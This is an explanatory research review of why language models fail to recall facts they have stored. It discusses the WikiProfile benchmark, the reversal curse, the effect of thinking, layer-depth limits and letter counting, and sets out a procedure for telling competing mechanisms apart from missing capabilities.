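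Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that the strongest models have stored nearly all such facts but often fail to recall them. Their evidence comes from a benchmark called WikiProfile, and the result depends heavily on how the benchmark defines "stored" and "known" facts.

### How WikiProfile scores a fact

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things that an article mentions in a particular order. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money names the band first and its bassist, Bobby Paterson, later. A *direct* question asks for whatever came later (the bassist), and a *reverse* question asks for whatever came first (the band). Each fact has ten questions:

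- Two encoding questions start with the article's own text, up to the point where the answer would appear. The model either continues the sentence or answers a direct question put in its place.
- Four knowledge questions leave out the article. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one version close to the article's wording and one in everyday language.
- Four more questions offer the knowledge questions as multiple choice, with four options.

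Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models each question eight times, with and without *thinking* (writing out intermediate steps before the answer). A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. A fact counts as *encoded* if the model passes at least one encoding question without thinking, and as *known* if it passes every knowledge question.

Take an invented fact, that the folk band Tallow Street gave its first concert at Corran Hall, and some invented scores:

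| Question | Right answers out of 8 | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the article | 3 | No |
| Answer a question after the article's opening | 6 | Yes |
| Direct, article's wording | 8 | Yes |
| Direct, everyday wording | 7 | Yes |
| Reverse, article's wording | 5 | Yes |
| Reverse, everyday wording | 4 | No |

The fact counts as encoded because the model passed one of the first two questions, but not as known because it failed one of the other four. WikiProfile would record a *recall failure*, even though 24 of the 32 answers to the knowledge questions were right. If encoding required passing both questions and knowledge required passing only one of the four, the same answers would make the fact known but not encoded.

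Calderon and colleagues use different rules for encoding and knowing a fact because reproducing it once is enough to show that the model stored it, whereas someone who knows a fact should be able to give it however the question is put. But the rules alone can create a large gap between the two results. If a model passed each type of question 90 percent of the time, independently, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99 percent of the facts (passing at least one of two) and know only 0.9⁴ = 66 percent (passing all four). Answers about the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect must be smaller.

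The encoding questions also test only one direction, since both ask for the thing the article mentions later. If a fine-tuned model can say what Daphne Barrington directed but can't name her when asked about the film, WikiProfile's rules count this as a recall failure, even though training apparently never formed the reverse link. A fact can therefore count as "encoded" even if the model hasn't stored it in a form it can use in reverse.

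### What the models recalled

The table divides the facts into four groups for two of the strongest models in the study and two smaller ones.

| Model | Encoded, known without thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, not known even with thinking | Not encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72% | 15% | 11% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 22% | 12% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36% | 9% | 32% | 24% |
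| Gemma 3 1B | 1% | 1% | 13% | 86% |

Gemini-3-Pro encoded 98 percent of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95 percent. Without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 26 percent of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34 percent. In the Gemma family, larger models left far fewer facts unencoded but had more recall failures.

Reverse questions were harder for 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74 percent. Each score requires only two passes, so the rule about passing all four questions can't explain the difference.

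Combined with the table, these figures suggest that out of 100 facts GPT-5 had encoded, it would answer roughly 65 in both directions, fail 18 only in reverse, fail 9 only in the direct direction, and fail 8 in both. So about half of its recall failures occur only in reverse. About a quarter occur only in the direct direction, which the reversal curse can't explain.

In multiple choice, however, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model without a two-way association should struggle with reverse questions in any format. They conclude that the reversal curse is a problem of recall.

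### How a model can recognise an answer it can't produce

The argument fails if multiple choice lets a model use its one-way knowledge. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this by controlling how they trained models on the facts. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, then asked for the name that matched a description. The scores for open questions measure how many words of the correct answer appeared in the reply.

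| Order in training | Name from description, no options | Name from description, four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

In the first row, the models almost never produced the name but usually picked it from the answer options. In the second row, they nearly always produced the name but did little better than chance (25 percent) at picking it from the options.

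Lin and colleagues argue that the models start from the names in the options and try to recall what they know about each person, which works only if the training text put the name before the description. When the researchers asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, that fact began with a name in 71 to 97 percent of cases. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, had composed it, and chose him. Neither longer training nor practice on multiple-choice questions about other people solved the problem.

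A model can therefore pass a reverse multiple-choice test with knowledge that runs only from name to description. In WikiProfile, the options for a reverse question are of the kind that the article names first. The model can start with the option "Love and Money", recall its bassist, and compare him with the one in the question. If it does this, reverse multiple choice should be about as easy as direct multiple choice, which is what Calderon and colleagues found. Their result is compatible with a two-way association but isn't evidence for one.

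Some options are also easy to rule out. The reverse question about Love and Money asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the wrong options is Friends Again. Other reverse questions, such as "Which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?", need extra details to have a unique answer. A model could answer this one from what it knows about Cortellesi, without connecting the festival to the film. The same is true of the open questions, so the nine-point gap for GPT-5 may understate how hard it is to reverse a fact.

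Models can also recognize a fact before they can recall it for reasons unrelated to direction. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to verify whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce it, and for a time they verified facts well above chance while producing almost none. Further training on unrelated facts then damaged their ability to produce the facts much more than their ability to verify them.

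In Davidson and colleagues' example, the training sentences put the disease before the cure, as the question does, so the model didn't have to reverse anything. A weakly learned link between the two may be enough to pick an answer from a short list but not to produce it from scratch. Their experiments also show that a model's acceptance of an answer can be weak evidence, because models retrained on a changed fact produced only the new answer but still verified both the old and the new one as correct.

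### Whether the training text already contained the reverse

GPT-5's 74 percent on reverse questions is far above the near-zero scores of the fine-tuned models. The simplest explanation is that many facts appear online in both orders. An article about Bobby Paterson may mention him before the band, and an article about the band may do the opposite. A model that learned from both articles would have a separate link in each direction and would not need to reverse either one. Pretraining text could also contain sentences that build a reverse link indirectly, as the identity statements did in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

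*The Factorization Curse* (2024) gives some evidence for this from a test built on Wikipedia passages. After fine-tuning on the passages, Mistral 7B answered only about 5 percent of the backward questions correctly, far below its score on the forward ones. It had scored about the same on backward questions when fine-tuning began, so the new training evidently did little to help it answer them. The paper suggests that the original training text had already stated some of these facts in the other order.

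He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, went further by searching the training text itself. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and counted how often each name appeared in an 11-terabyte collection. They asked the 32-billion-parameter model about relations that hold equally in both directions, such as marriage. When one spouse appeared at least 100,000 times and the other fewer than 1,000 times, the model accepted 71 percent of the marriages with the famous person named first, but 45 percent with the order switched. When both were famous, it accepted 67 percent in either order.

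We would expect this if text about famous people covers their relationships in both orders. But He and colleagues counted names rather than statements of these relationships, so famous people may be easier for the model to handle in any order. The scores also cover only true statements, so a general tendency to say "yes" when a sentence starts with a familiar name would produce the same pattern.

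The result also complicates the finding that models recognise reversed facts equally well, because order affected recognition even though both names were in the question. WikiProfile reports one average for all its facts, which could hide such differences.

Controlling the pretraining itself gives a cleaner comparison. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) trained some models on ordinary text plus a reversed copy, and others on the same text in normal order only. Another model was trained on twice as much ordinary text to match the total amount of training. The paper tested the models on real facts and concluded that reverse training during pretraining can make a model robust against the reversal curse. The reversed copy contains no new facts, so if ordinary pretraining had already stored facts in a form that works in both directions, practice at producing the words in reverse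 should have been largely unnecessary.

Experiments in which researchers controlled the training provide little evidence that models store facts in such a two-way form. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that even in models that had learned to answer in both directions, the two directions looked like separate entries. But none of these studies used a model as large as GPT-5, and a larger model might store facts differently.

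### What thinking adds

When models built for thinking were allowed to think, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20 percent of the facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mainly helps a model reach facts it has already stored. They rule out the possibility that thinking only makes answers more varied, because it also made these models give right answers more consistently.

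The contrast between encoded and unencoded facts arises partly because encoded facts start closer to being classified as "known". An encoded fact can miss that category by a single answer, as with Tallow Street, while the model has usually failed several questions about an unencoded one. The unencoded group is also very small in the best models, at about 40 facts for Gemini-3-Pro.

Thinking shrank GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two, but this doesn't show that thinking specifically remedies reversal. It removed about 12 of 17 points of failure on direct questions (70 percent) and about 19 of 26 on reverse questions (73 percent). Because there were more reverse failures to begin with, the gap would have shrunk in much the same way if thinking had repaired the same share of all failures, whatever their cause.

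Thinking could also let a model answer without the reverse link by testing candidates. For instance, it might list Scottish bands from the 1980s until it reaches one whose bassist was Bobby Paterson.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, examined why thinking helps models answer simple factual questions. The models' written steps often list candidate answers or related facts. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's steps with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was still higher than without thinking, rising from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. The filler contains no candidate answers, so some of the benefit must come from the extra computation alone. But when the researchers allowed up to 100 attempts per question, filler recovered only part of the gain from real thinking.

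In another experiment, they extracted the facts from the model's written steps and gave them back to it with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the gain. For example, the model could name the tenth king of Nepal after seeing a list of the first nine, but not after filler of the same length.

The researchers removed any statement that explicitly linked the right answer to the question, but not every mention of the answer, so a list of facts could still include the right name among several candidates. The experiment shows that the content of the steps matters, but not whether the steps help by giving the model candidates to test or by serving as a more general reminder. The researchers also didn't compare direct and reverse questions.

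The content can also lower accuracy. On the second set of questions, 71 percent of the model's final answers were right when every intermediate fact the researchers could check was true, but only 32 percent were right when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because harder questions produce more errors of both kinds, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

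### Observations that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true at once, even for the same model. They do make different predictions, however.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The model stores facts in a two-way form | Without options or thinking, it can answer some reverse questions about facts that its training text states in only one order |
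| The training text contained the reverse | Reverse answers become more common with the number of passages that put the facts in the reverse order, and are close to chance where there are none |
| Multiple choice allows forward testing | The model recognises reverse answers only for facts that it can use in the direct direction |
| Thinking generates and tests candidates | Thinking helps most when the written steps mention the right name as a candidate, and filler helps much less with reverse questions than with direct ones |

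The first two rows require searching the training text for whole statements, not just names. Developers could do this for their own models, and outside researchers could do it for OLMo 2. WikiProfile's existing data would allow a rougher check. If reverse answers depend on reverse statements in the training text, the gap between the two directions should be larger for obscure facts, which fewer documents mention. Calderon and colleagues report that obscure facts are harder to recall. Gemini-3-Pro recalled 63 percent of the encoded facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 85 percent of those from the most-visited fifth. But they analyse popularity and direction separately.

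For models with public parameters, such as Gemma 3, researchers could also repeat Berglund and colleagues' likelihood test on reverse questions that the model gets wrong. If the model assigns the right name no higher probability than similar wrong names, the question probably doesn't activate any link to the right name. A higher probability would suggest a link or partial knowledge, such as the band's nationality.

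### Where a recall failure belongs

A *recall failure* is a pattern of behaviour in which a model can produce a fact in one context but not in another where the same fact would answer the question. The model has at least some knowledge of the fact, so it would be wrong to record the fact as missing. The model could still lack the capability to answer that kind of question, because it may have no pathway from Bobby Paterson to the band.

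A recall failure also doesn't show that pathways competed. WikiProfile records only the models' answers, so it can't show whether a competing pathway outweighed the correct one. A weak link or a question that doesn't trigger retrieval would look the same in those answers. Until there is evidence from inside the model, we can conclude only that recall failed for an unknown reason.

The category still helps in choosing a remedy. More training text about a fact may be unnecessary if the model can already produce that fact in another context. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't by default make the best use of thinking to recall facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this.

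The reversal curse can therefore have different causes in different models. In the fine-tuned GPT-3, the evidence suggests a missing link. GPT-5 answers most reverse questions and recovers most of the others by thinking. Its remaining errors could come from missing links, weak links and competition, in proportions that nobody has measured.

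## Errors that fit neither diagnosis

Recall failures aren't the only errors that fit neither diagnosis well. A model may have the right procedure but get a wrong result partway through, or run out of layers before it finishes. The form of the input may hide the information needed to answer the question. Some procedures also work on short inputs but not on long ones. Suppressing a competing mechanism or teaching the model a missing fact usually isn't enough to fix these errors.

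### A wrong result partway through

*Physics of Language Models* trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on computer-generated maths problems, such as working out how many backpacks a school has from facts about its classrooms. The models write solutions that compute one quantity per sentence. The hard part is choosing the order, because the models can compute a quantity only after computing everything it depends on. They solved about 99 percent of problems that were no longer than those in the training data.

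The researchers trained a probe to read, before each sentence, whether a given quantity was both ready to be computed and necessary for the final answer. The probe was right about 98 to 99 percent of the time over all quantities. In incorrect solutions, it was right only 40 to 61 percent of the time, depending on the set of problems, about the first quantity the model should not have computed at that point. In the other cases, the model's internal state marked the wrong quantity as the next step before the model wrote it.

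If pathways were competing, the probe should detect the right verdict even though the model writes the wrong one. When the probe detects the same wrong verdict that the model then writes, there is no sign of a suppressed right verdict, so removing a competing pathway would probably not reveal one. But the model solves nearly all problems of this kind, so it doesn't lack the capability either.

The paper concludes that the models' errors mainly stem from such mistaken internal states. The figures don't support a claim that strong, since the probe was right about half the time. Some quantities are also harder than others, and the model and the probe may get the harder ones wrong independently. A fairer comparison would use equally hard quantities from correct solutions.

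The evidence is better for correct solutions that contained an unnecessary step. In 51 to 84 percent of cases, a probe had already classified that step as necessary before the model began writing the solution. These mistakes were therefore mostly in place by then, rather than being accidents of choosing one word at a time.

### Running out of layers

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) collected questions of this kind that six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered wrongly. Each model had answered both halves correctly when asked them separately. The researchers left out questions that a model could answer without "Imagine" or without "the performer of", since it might be answering those by association alone.

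They then copied activations into a second prompt that leads the model to describe them in words. "John Lennon" usually appeared in the early layers, at the word "Imagine", and "Yoko Ono" appeared in later layers at the last token. This suggests how the model could fail even if it has both facts. Different layers store different information, so if "John Lennon" appears too late, the computation may already have passed the layers that could look up his spouse.

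The timing only modestly supports this explanation. In LLaMA 3 8B, the first answer appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at layer 11.9 when it failed. In the other five models, the difference was at most about two layers, and in two of them the first answer appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

To test the explanation more directly, Biran and colleagues introduced *back-patching*, which gives the model a second chance to use its early layers:

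1. Run the question and record the vector at one token in a later layer, for example layer 20.
2. Run the same question again, but replace the vector at that token in an earlier layer, for example layer 8, with the recorded one.
3. Let the rest of the network run as usual and read the answer.
4. Repeat this for other pairs of layers.

The recorded vector comes from the model's own failed run, so it contains nothing that the researcher supplied. These are the shares of wrong answers that became right:

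| Model | Patched at "Imagine" | Patched at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

However, a question counted as recovered if *any* pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, and one with 80 layers has 3,160. If each of 496 pairs had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the right answer by accident, 39 percent of questions would count as recovered. Real pairs aren't independent, so accidental recoveries should be less common, but the study has no control to measure how common they are. Choosing the best pair for each question also requires knowing the right answer, so back-patching can be done without the answer only if the researcher fixes the pair in advance.

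In *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, Serval (2026) found that SmolLM3-3B correctly answered 96 percent of questions like "If today is Monday, then two days later it will be", but only 36 percent of two-step versions, where guessing gives 14 percent. Serval tried copying vectors between 78 pairs of layers, retested the best two pairs, and compared them with a control that patched in a vector from a question with a different answer. Copying from layer 16 to layer 13 beat the control by 8, 3, 8 and 9 percentage points in four comparisons. Copying from layer 19 to layer 10 beat it by 1, 9 and 1 points in three comparisons and fell 1 point short in the fourth.

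Serval concludes that effects of this size don't reliably show where the model computes the second step. The first pair came out ahead every time, so back-patching may have a real but small effect. Calendar arithmetic in one small model may also work differently from recalling facts about musicians.

Better evidence that depth matters comes from models that researchers trained themselves. In *Physics of Language Models*, a 20-layer model averaged 94 percent across the test sets, while a 4-layer model with about twice as many parameters averaged 69 percent. In a *DiscoLoop* (2026) experiment on artificial facts, running a transformer's layers twice allowed it to answer new two-step questions. Its accuracy was still far from perfect, especially on facts that had never been part of a two-step question in training. More depth therefore helps but doesn't seem to be enough.

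### Late answers or weak recall

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, propose a different explanation for failures on multi-step questions. They think early layers recall many related facts at once, including the final answer, and attention in later layers selects the ones relevant to the question. On this account, back-patching works because it strengthens a weak early trace of "Yoko Ono", not because it gives the model more layers in which to look up John Lennon's spouse.

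Their main evidence is that the final answer sometimes becomes readable before the intermediate ones. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, compared with layer 5.6 for the first intermediate answer. A strict step-by-step process couldn't produce this order. But on two-step questions, the kind Biran and colleagues studied, the intermediate answer came first on average, at layer 4.6 compared with layer 10.1 for the final answer. The final answer still came first in 37 percent of the two-step questions where both were readable.

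The early readings are also noisy, because the method can produce common names, such as those of countries, by accident. One of the filters that Liu and colleagues used to reduce this noise nearly eliminated the four-step difference (layer 5.8 against 5.9). In GPT-J, the other model they tested, the final answer to four-step questions appeared well after the first intermediate answer.

The two accounts make different predictions:

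| Observation | If the first answer comes too late | If early recall is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that back-patching repairs | Mostly those where "John Lennon" appears late | Mostly those where the early trace of "Yoko Ono" is faint |
| Strengthening that early trace without first finding "John Lennon" | Helps little | Helps |
| Order of answers in longer chains | Intermediate answers come first | The final answer can come first |

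Neither study reports the comparison in the first row, although it needs only measurements they already make. The weak-recall account is also hard to refute with back-patching alone. Liu and colleagues allow the intermediate and final answers to strengthen recall of each other, so almost any successful patch would fit the account.

Both accounts predict that written reasoning will help. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name enters the network at the first layer, and the model can use all its layers to find his spouse. Building a larger model may help less than expected. Mor Geva, one of Biran's co-authors, explains in Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* that larger models tend to use the first half of their layers on a single fact, however many layers they have.

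Under the definition in the first section, a model that runs out of layers lacks the capability to answer two-step questions directly. But it can retrieve each of the two facts, so teaching it the facts again wouldn't address the problem.

### Letters inside tokens

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as individual letters. To count the Ds in one pass, it must have learned how each token is spelled, and it must retrieve those spellings and add up the matches.

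DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing, spelled out the word, checked each letter and correctly answered 1. Spelling out the word turns each letter into a token that the model can read directly, so it can count with a series of easy comparisons. But written reasoning also gives the model more computation, so R1's success doesn't show whether V3 failed because of the input problem or because it had too little computation.

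Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that letter counting fails because of competing mechanisms. They asked open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to choose among counts of 1, 2 and 3, and the models did little better than guessing. In most layers, a probe at the end of the word could read the right count more than 80 percent of the time, even for words the probe had not seen in training. The last layers then shifted probability towards a stock answer, usually "1" in the Qwen and Gemma models.

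Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter. A probe for "p" only has to detect how many times "p" occurs in a word, while the model also has to work out from the prompt which letter to count. The probe could succeed even if the model has stored only the word's spelling. The probes were less accurate at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. The researchers didn't test whether switching off the late components restores the right count, so competition is plausible but unproven.

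These findings come from small models and from models that answered without written steps. R1 could already count letters reliably in 2025, so letter counting is not a general weakness of language models. Researchers should test a current model with and without written reasoning before attributing this weakness to it.

### Models too simple for the task

Kalai and colleagues distinguish a model that happens to fit a task badly from a *class* of models in which no member could do the task. Their example of the second problem is a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from only the two words before it. It has to complete these sentences:

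- "She lost it and was completely out of ..." (her mind)
- "He lost it and was completely out of ..." (his mind)

The model's input is only "out of" in both sentences, so it must assign the same probabilities to the possible continuations in each. If it outputs "her mind" with probability q and "his mind" otherwise, it is wrong with probability 1 − q on the first sentence and q on the second. Its average error rate over the two sentences is one half, whatever the training data.

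Kalai and colleagues prove a more general version for questions with one right answer among C options:

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

Here, opt is the lowest error rate any model in the class could achieve when judging whether a proposed answer is valid, on a test where half the answers are valid. For the trigram model, C is 2 and opt is 1/2, so the error rate is again at least 1/2.

A proof that a model can't produce the right answer, because of its architecture or how much text it can see, is the firmest way to establish that a capability is absent, since it doesn't depend on finding the right prompt or intervention. More training would help with an ordinary missing fact, but here the model needs to see more of the text or have a different architecture. Such proofs are rarely available for large transformers, whose possible behaviours are much harder to characterise.

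### Capabilities with a limited range

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how often "apple" appeared in a list. Qwen2.5-1.5B counted up to eight apples correctly but got ten wrong. With commas between the words, it got ten right too. Whether this model can count repeated words therefore depends on the length and punctuation of the lists in the test.

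Llama-3.2-3B also miscounted ten apples separated by spaces, answering "14", but counted correctly when commas separated them. Llama-3.2-1B answered "8" in both formats. Two larger Qwen models counted ten apples correctly but didn't detect when a banana replaced the fifth one, so even they had only part of the ability the task might seem to require.

Venkatesh attributes the wrong counts to a feed-forward block near the end of the network that overwrites the right count. A probe could read the right count almost perfectly in Llama-3.2-1B from the first layer onwards. But in lists made up only of apples, the number of apples also determines the length of the prompt, so the probe may have read the length instead. Switching off the block changed the wrong answer, which shows that the block affects the output, but not that it overwrote a right answer.

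The controls in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) address part of this problem. They include leaving one count out of the probe's training data and training a matched probe on the number the model writes. Training a probe on lists that include other words would also help, because the number of apples could then vary while the list's length stayed the same.

A capability can also weaken gradually as problems get longer. In *Physics of Language Models*, a 12-layer model trained on problems of up to 15 steps solved 99 percent of 15-step problems, 92 percent of 20-step problems and 78 percent of 23-step problems. An evaluator who requires 90 percent accuracy would conclude that the model has the capability at 20 steps but not at 23, although the scores give no evidence that it changes method in between.

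### A test for each case

| Possible cause | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong intermediate result | Probe for that result, then replace it with the right one | The probe reads the error before the model writes it, and the later steps work after the replacement |
| Too few layers | Have the model write the intermediate answer, and back-patch with a pair of layers chosen on other questions | Both help, but patching from an unrelated question does not |
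| Input that hides the content | Present the same content in a readable form, such as separate letters | The errors mostly disappear |
| Model class too simple | Look for questions with different answers that give the model the same usable input | No choice of parameters can answer both correctly |
| Limited range | Vary length, format and content one at a time | Accuracy is high in one part of the range and falls outside it |

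These tests can overlap. For example, separating the letters of a word does the spelling for the model and also shortens the rest of the task. If the errors disappear, the evaluator should check that the model still fails on a word of the same length when it has to do the spelling itself.

### Two kinds of error or one scale

The difficult cases raise the question of whether competition and absence are different kinds of error or two ends of a scale of support for the right answer. Consider the margin s − r, where s is the model's support for the right answer and r is the strength of the rival. If r is 4, a model with s = 3.9 is almost right. A model with s = 0.1 will fail nearly every test and look as if it lacks the capability, but it differs from the first model only in degree.

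The results on two-step questions fit a scale on which abilities can be partly formed. Biran and colleagues could read the final answer at the last token in 71 to 86 percent of successes, depending on the model, and in 33 to 65 percent of failures. Liu and colleagues also found later facts less often in failures, but still found some. Training changes a model's parameters gradually, so it probably leaves many abilities half-formed. When researchers call an ability absent, it may often be present but too weak for them to detect.

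The main argument that competing mechanisms and missing capabilities differ in kind is that neither removing the competing mechanism nor amplifying the model's own signal helps when the model has no support at all for the correct answer. The one-layer model of the reversal curse is an example. GPT-2 XL's addition, which no rescaling improved, may be a similar case in a real model.

A scale based on single answers also doesn't show whether support for the right answer depends on the question. A model may slightly favour "dog" because the word is common, which produces positive support on one question even if the model can't process negation. Conversely, a working procedure that starts from a wrong intermediate result can push towards the wrong final answer, making support for the right answer negative even though the model has the capability.

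The scale therefore describes a single answer well, but a capability covers a range of questions. If support shifts towards the new right answer when the question changes, even weakly, the model has something that can be amplified or uncovered. If it doesn't, the model lacks the capability, even if the right answer to one question happens to have a lot of support.

A small sample can't distinguish a very weak dependence from none, so this measurement is still a matter of degree. Researchers could learn more by measuring the dependence for many separate skills in the same model. If the two diagnoses describe different kinds of error, the failed skills should form one cluster near zero and another well above it. A continuous spread would favour treating the diagnoses as two ends of a scale.

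## Reaching a verdict when the tests disagree

These tests often give conflicting results on the same errors. A probe may detect the right answer to a question that the model gets wrong however it is worded, or an ablation may correct an error where the probe found nothing. To combine such results, researchers need an order for the tests, a standard of evidence for each verdict, and an estimate of how often each test misleads.

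### The tests in order

The first tests in this table take little effort and give the model little information about the answer. Rewording also finds the successful prompts from which a researcher can copy activations in later tests.

| Test | If pathways compete | If the capability is absent | Commonest false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the scoring and answer format | The answer is still wrong | The answer is still wrong | Counting a right answer in an unexpected form as an error |
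| 2. Reword the question without removing the hard part | Some wordings give right answers more often than guessing would | Right answers are no more common than guessing would produce | Taking one lucky answer in many attempts for knowledge |
| 3. Compare the right answer's probability with those of similar wrong answers | Often higher, but possibly much lower if training has pushed it down | About the same | Taking partial knowledge, such as the right country, for the full answer |
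| 4. Probe the failed runs | The probe reads the right answer on new questions | The probe reads the ingredients at most | Assuming that the model uses what the probe reads |
| 5. Weaken a rival chosen on other questions | The right answer takes the lead | Another wrong answer leads, or the candidates tie | Taking a rise to chance level for a repair |
| 6. Amplify the model's own signal, or copy activations from a successful wording | Both can restore the answer | Amplifying does nothing, and no wording succeeds reliably enough to copy from | Crediting the failed run with an answer that came from the successful one |
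| 7. Train briefly on other questions | Accuracy on new questions jumps after a few examples | Accuracy rises slowly or not at all | Taking a newly learned answer format for a recovered skill |
| 8. Search the training text, if it is public | The text contains the fact or exercises the skill | The text never required the answer in this form | Counting names instead of whole statements |

The table leaves out the answer-directed push, which is useful only for checking that the code works. The fifth test can fail even when there is a rival mechanism, because redundant pathways can compensate for an ablated component, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out.

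### Four verdicts

The verdict *competition shown* requires an answer-blind intervention that weakens a rival mechanism and makes the right answer the model's top choice. The intervention must do this clearly more often than weakening random components of the same kind, and it must leave most already correct answers unchanged. The restored answer must also change when the question does, since otherwise it may be a default.

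*Answer available but no rival shown* means that the model gives the right answer more often than chance under some condition that doesn't supply that answer, but nobody has found what went wrong on the original prompt. Most recall failures belong in this category. A successful probe isn't enough for this verdict, especially if it scored candidates that the researcher put into the prompt.

The verdict *absent relative to the tests tried* requires a negative result from every test, and each test must have detected the capability in a comparable model known to have it. The verdict should list the tests and the range of questions they covered. It is much stronger if the training record or an analysis of the weights also predicts the gap.

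*Unresolved* covers everything else, including unexplained conflicts and tests that failed their own controls. Researchers tend to avoid this verdict, but a procedure that can't return it will give a confident answer when the evidence doesn't support one. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) includes this option in a procedure for choosing among models trained to forget certain facts. The procedure certified no model in 30 of 45 cases.

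### How much one result should count

A result is useful to the extent that it is likelier under one diagnosis than under the other. In terms of odds,

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if pathways compete) / P(result if the capability is absent)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the two diagnoses start out equally likely and a researcher edits the model to push it towards the right answer. The edit succeeds with probability 0.8 if mechanisms compete and 0.85 if the capability is missing, because the edit itself supplies the answer. The likelihood ratio is 0.94, so even a dramatic success provides almost no evidence, lowering the probability of competition from 50 to about 48 percent.

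An answer-blind ablation might succeed with probability 0.8 if pathways compete but only 0.05 if the capability is absent. The likelihood ratio for a success is then 16, which raises the chance of competition from 50 percent to 94 percent. The ratio for a failure is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, which lowers the chance from 50 percent to 17 percent.

The calculation changes when there is a third possible explanation, such as a prompt that doesn't trigger retrieval. Suppose that all three explanations are equally likely at first, and that some rewording succeeds with probability 0.6 under either competition or failed retrieval, but only 0.01 if the capability is missing. A success lowers the probability of a missing capability to below 1 percent and leaves the other two at just under 50 percent each. A successful rewording on its own therefore supports only the second verdict.

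Researchers can multiply the ratios from different tests only if the tests fail independently, which similar interventions usually don't.

### A batch of 200 errors

Suppose a model gives 200 wrong answers to negated questions like "An animal that cannot fly is a". All the numbers in this example are invented. The evaluator has already tried three tests on two other models, one that never learned to process negation and one that learned it and then learned to favour other answers:

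| Test | Positive when the skill is suppressed | Positive when the skill is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Right in at least four of ten rewordings | 60% | 1% |
| Probe ranks the right answer first of ten | 75% | 10% |
| Ablation restores the right answer | 80% | 5% |

The evaluator first reads the 200 answers. Twelve are right but in an unexpected form, and eight stop before naming an animal, which leaves 180 errors.

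The ablation corrects 84 of these errors, while removing random heads from the same layers corrects nine. Of 300 answers that were already right, 291 stay right. Pushing the model towards the right answer corrects 170 errors, but it also corrects 95 percent of the errors in the model that never learned negation, so the evaluator disregards this result.

| Result | Errors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
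| Scoring or format problem | 20 | Set aside |
| Ablation positive, and rewording or probe positive | 74 | Competition shown |
| Ablation negative, rewording positive | 30 | Answer available but no rival shown |
| Only the ablation positive | 10 | Unresolved |
| Only the probe positive | 14 | Unresolved |
| All three negative | 52 | Absent relative to the tests tried |

For the ten errors that only the ablation corrected, the three ratios are 16 for the ablation, 0.4/0.99 for the failed rewordings and 0.25/0.9 for the failed probe. Their product is 1.8, which turns even odds into a 64 percent probability of competition. The same calculation gives 39 percent for the 14 errors where only the probe succeeded. Both figures are too close to 50 percent for a verdict.

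For the 52 errors with no positive result, the estimated chance that competing mechanisms caused the error falls to 2 percent. This estimate is probably too low, since an especially strong competing mechanism could still cause the error on the same question after both the rewordings and the ablation.

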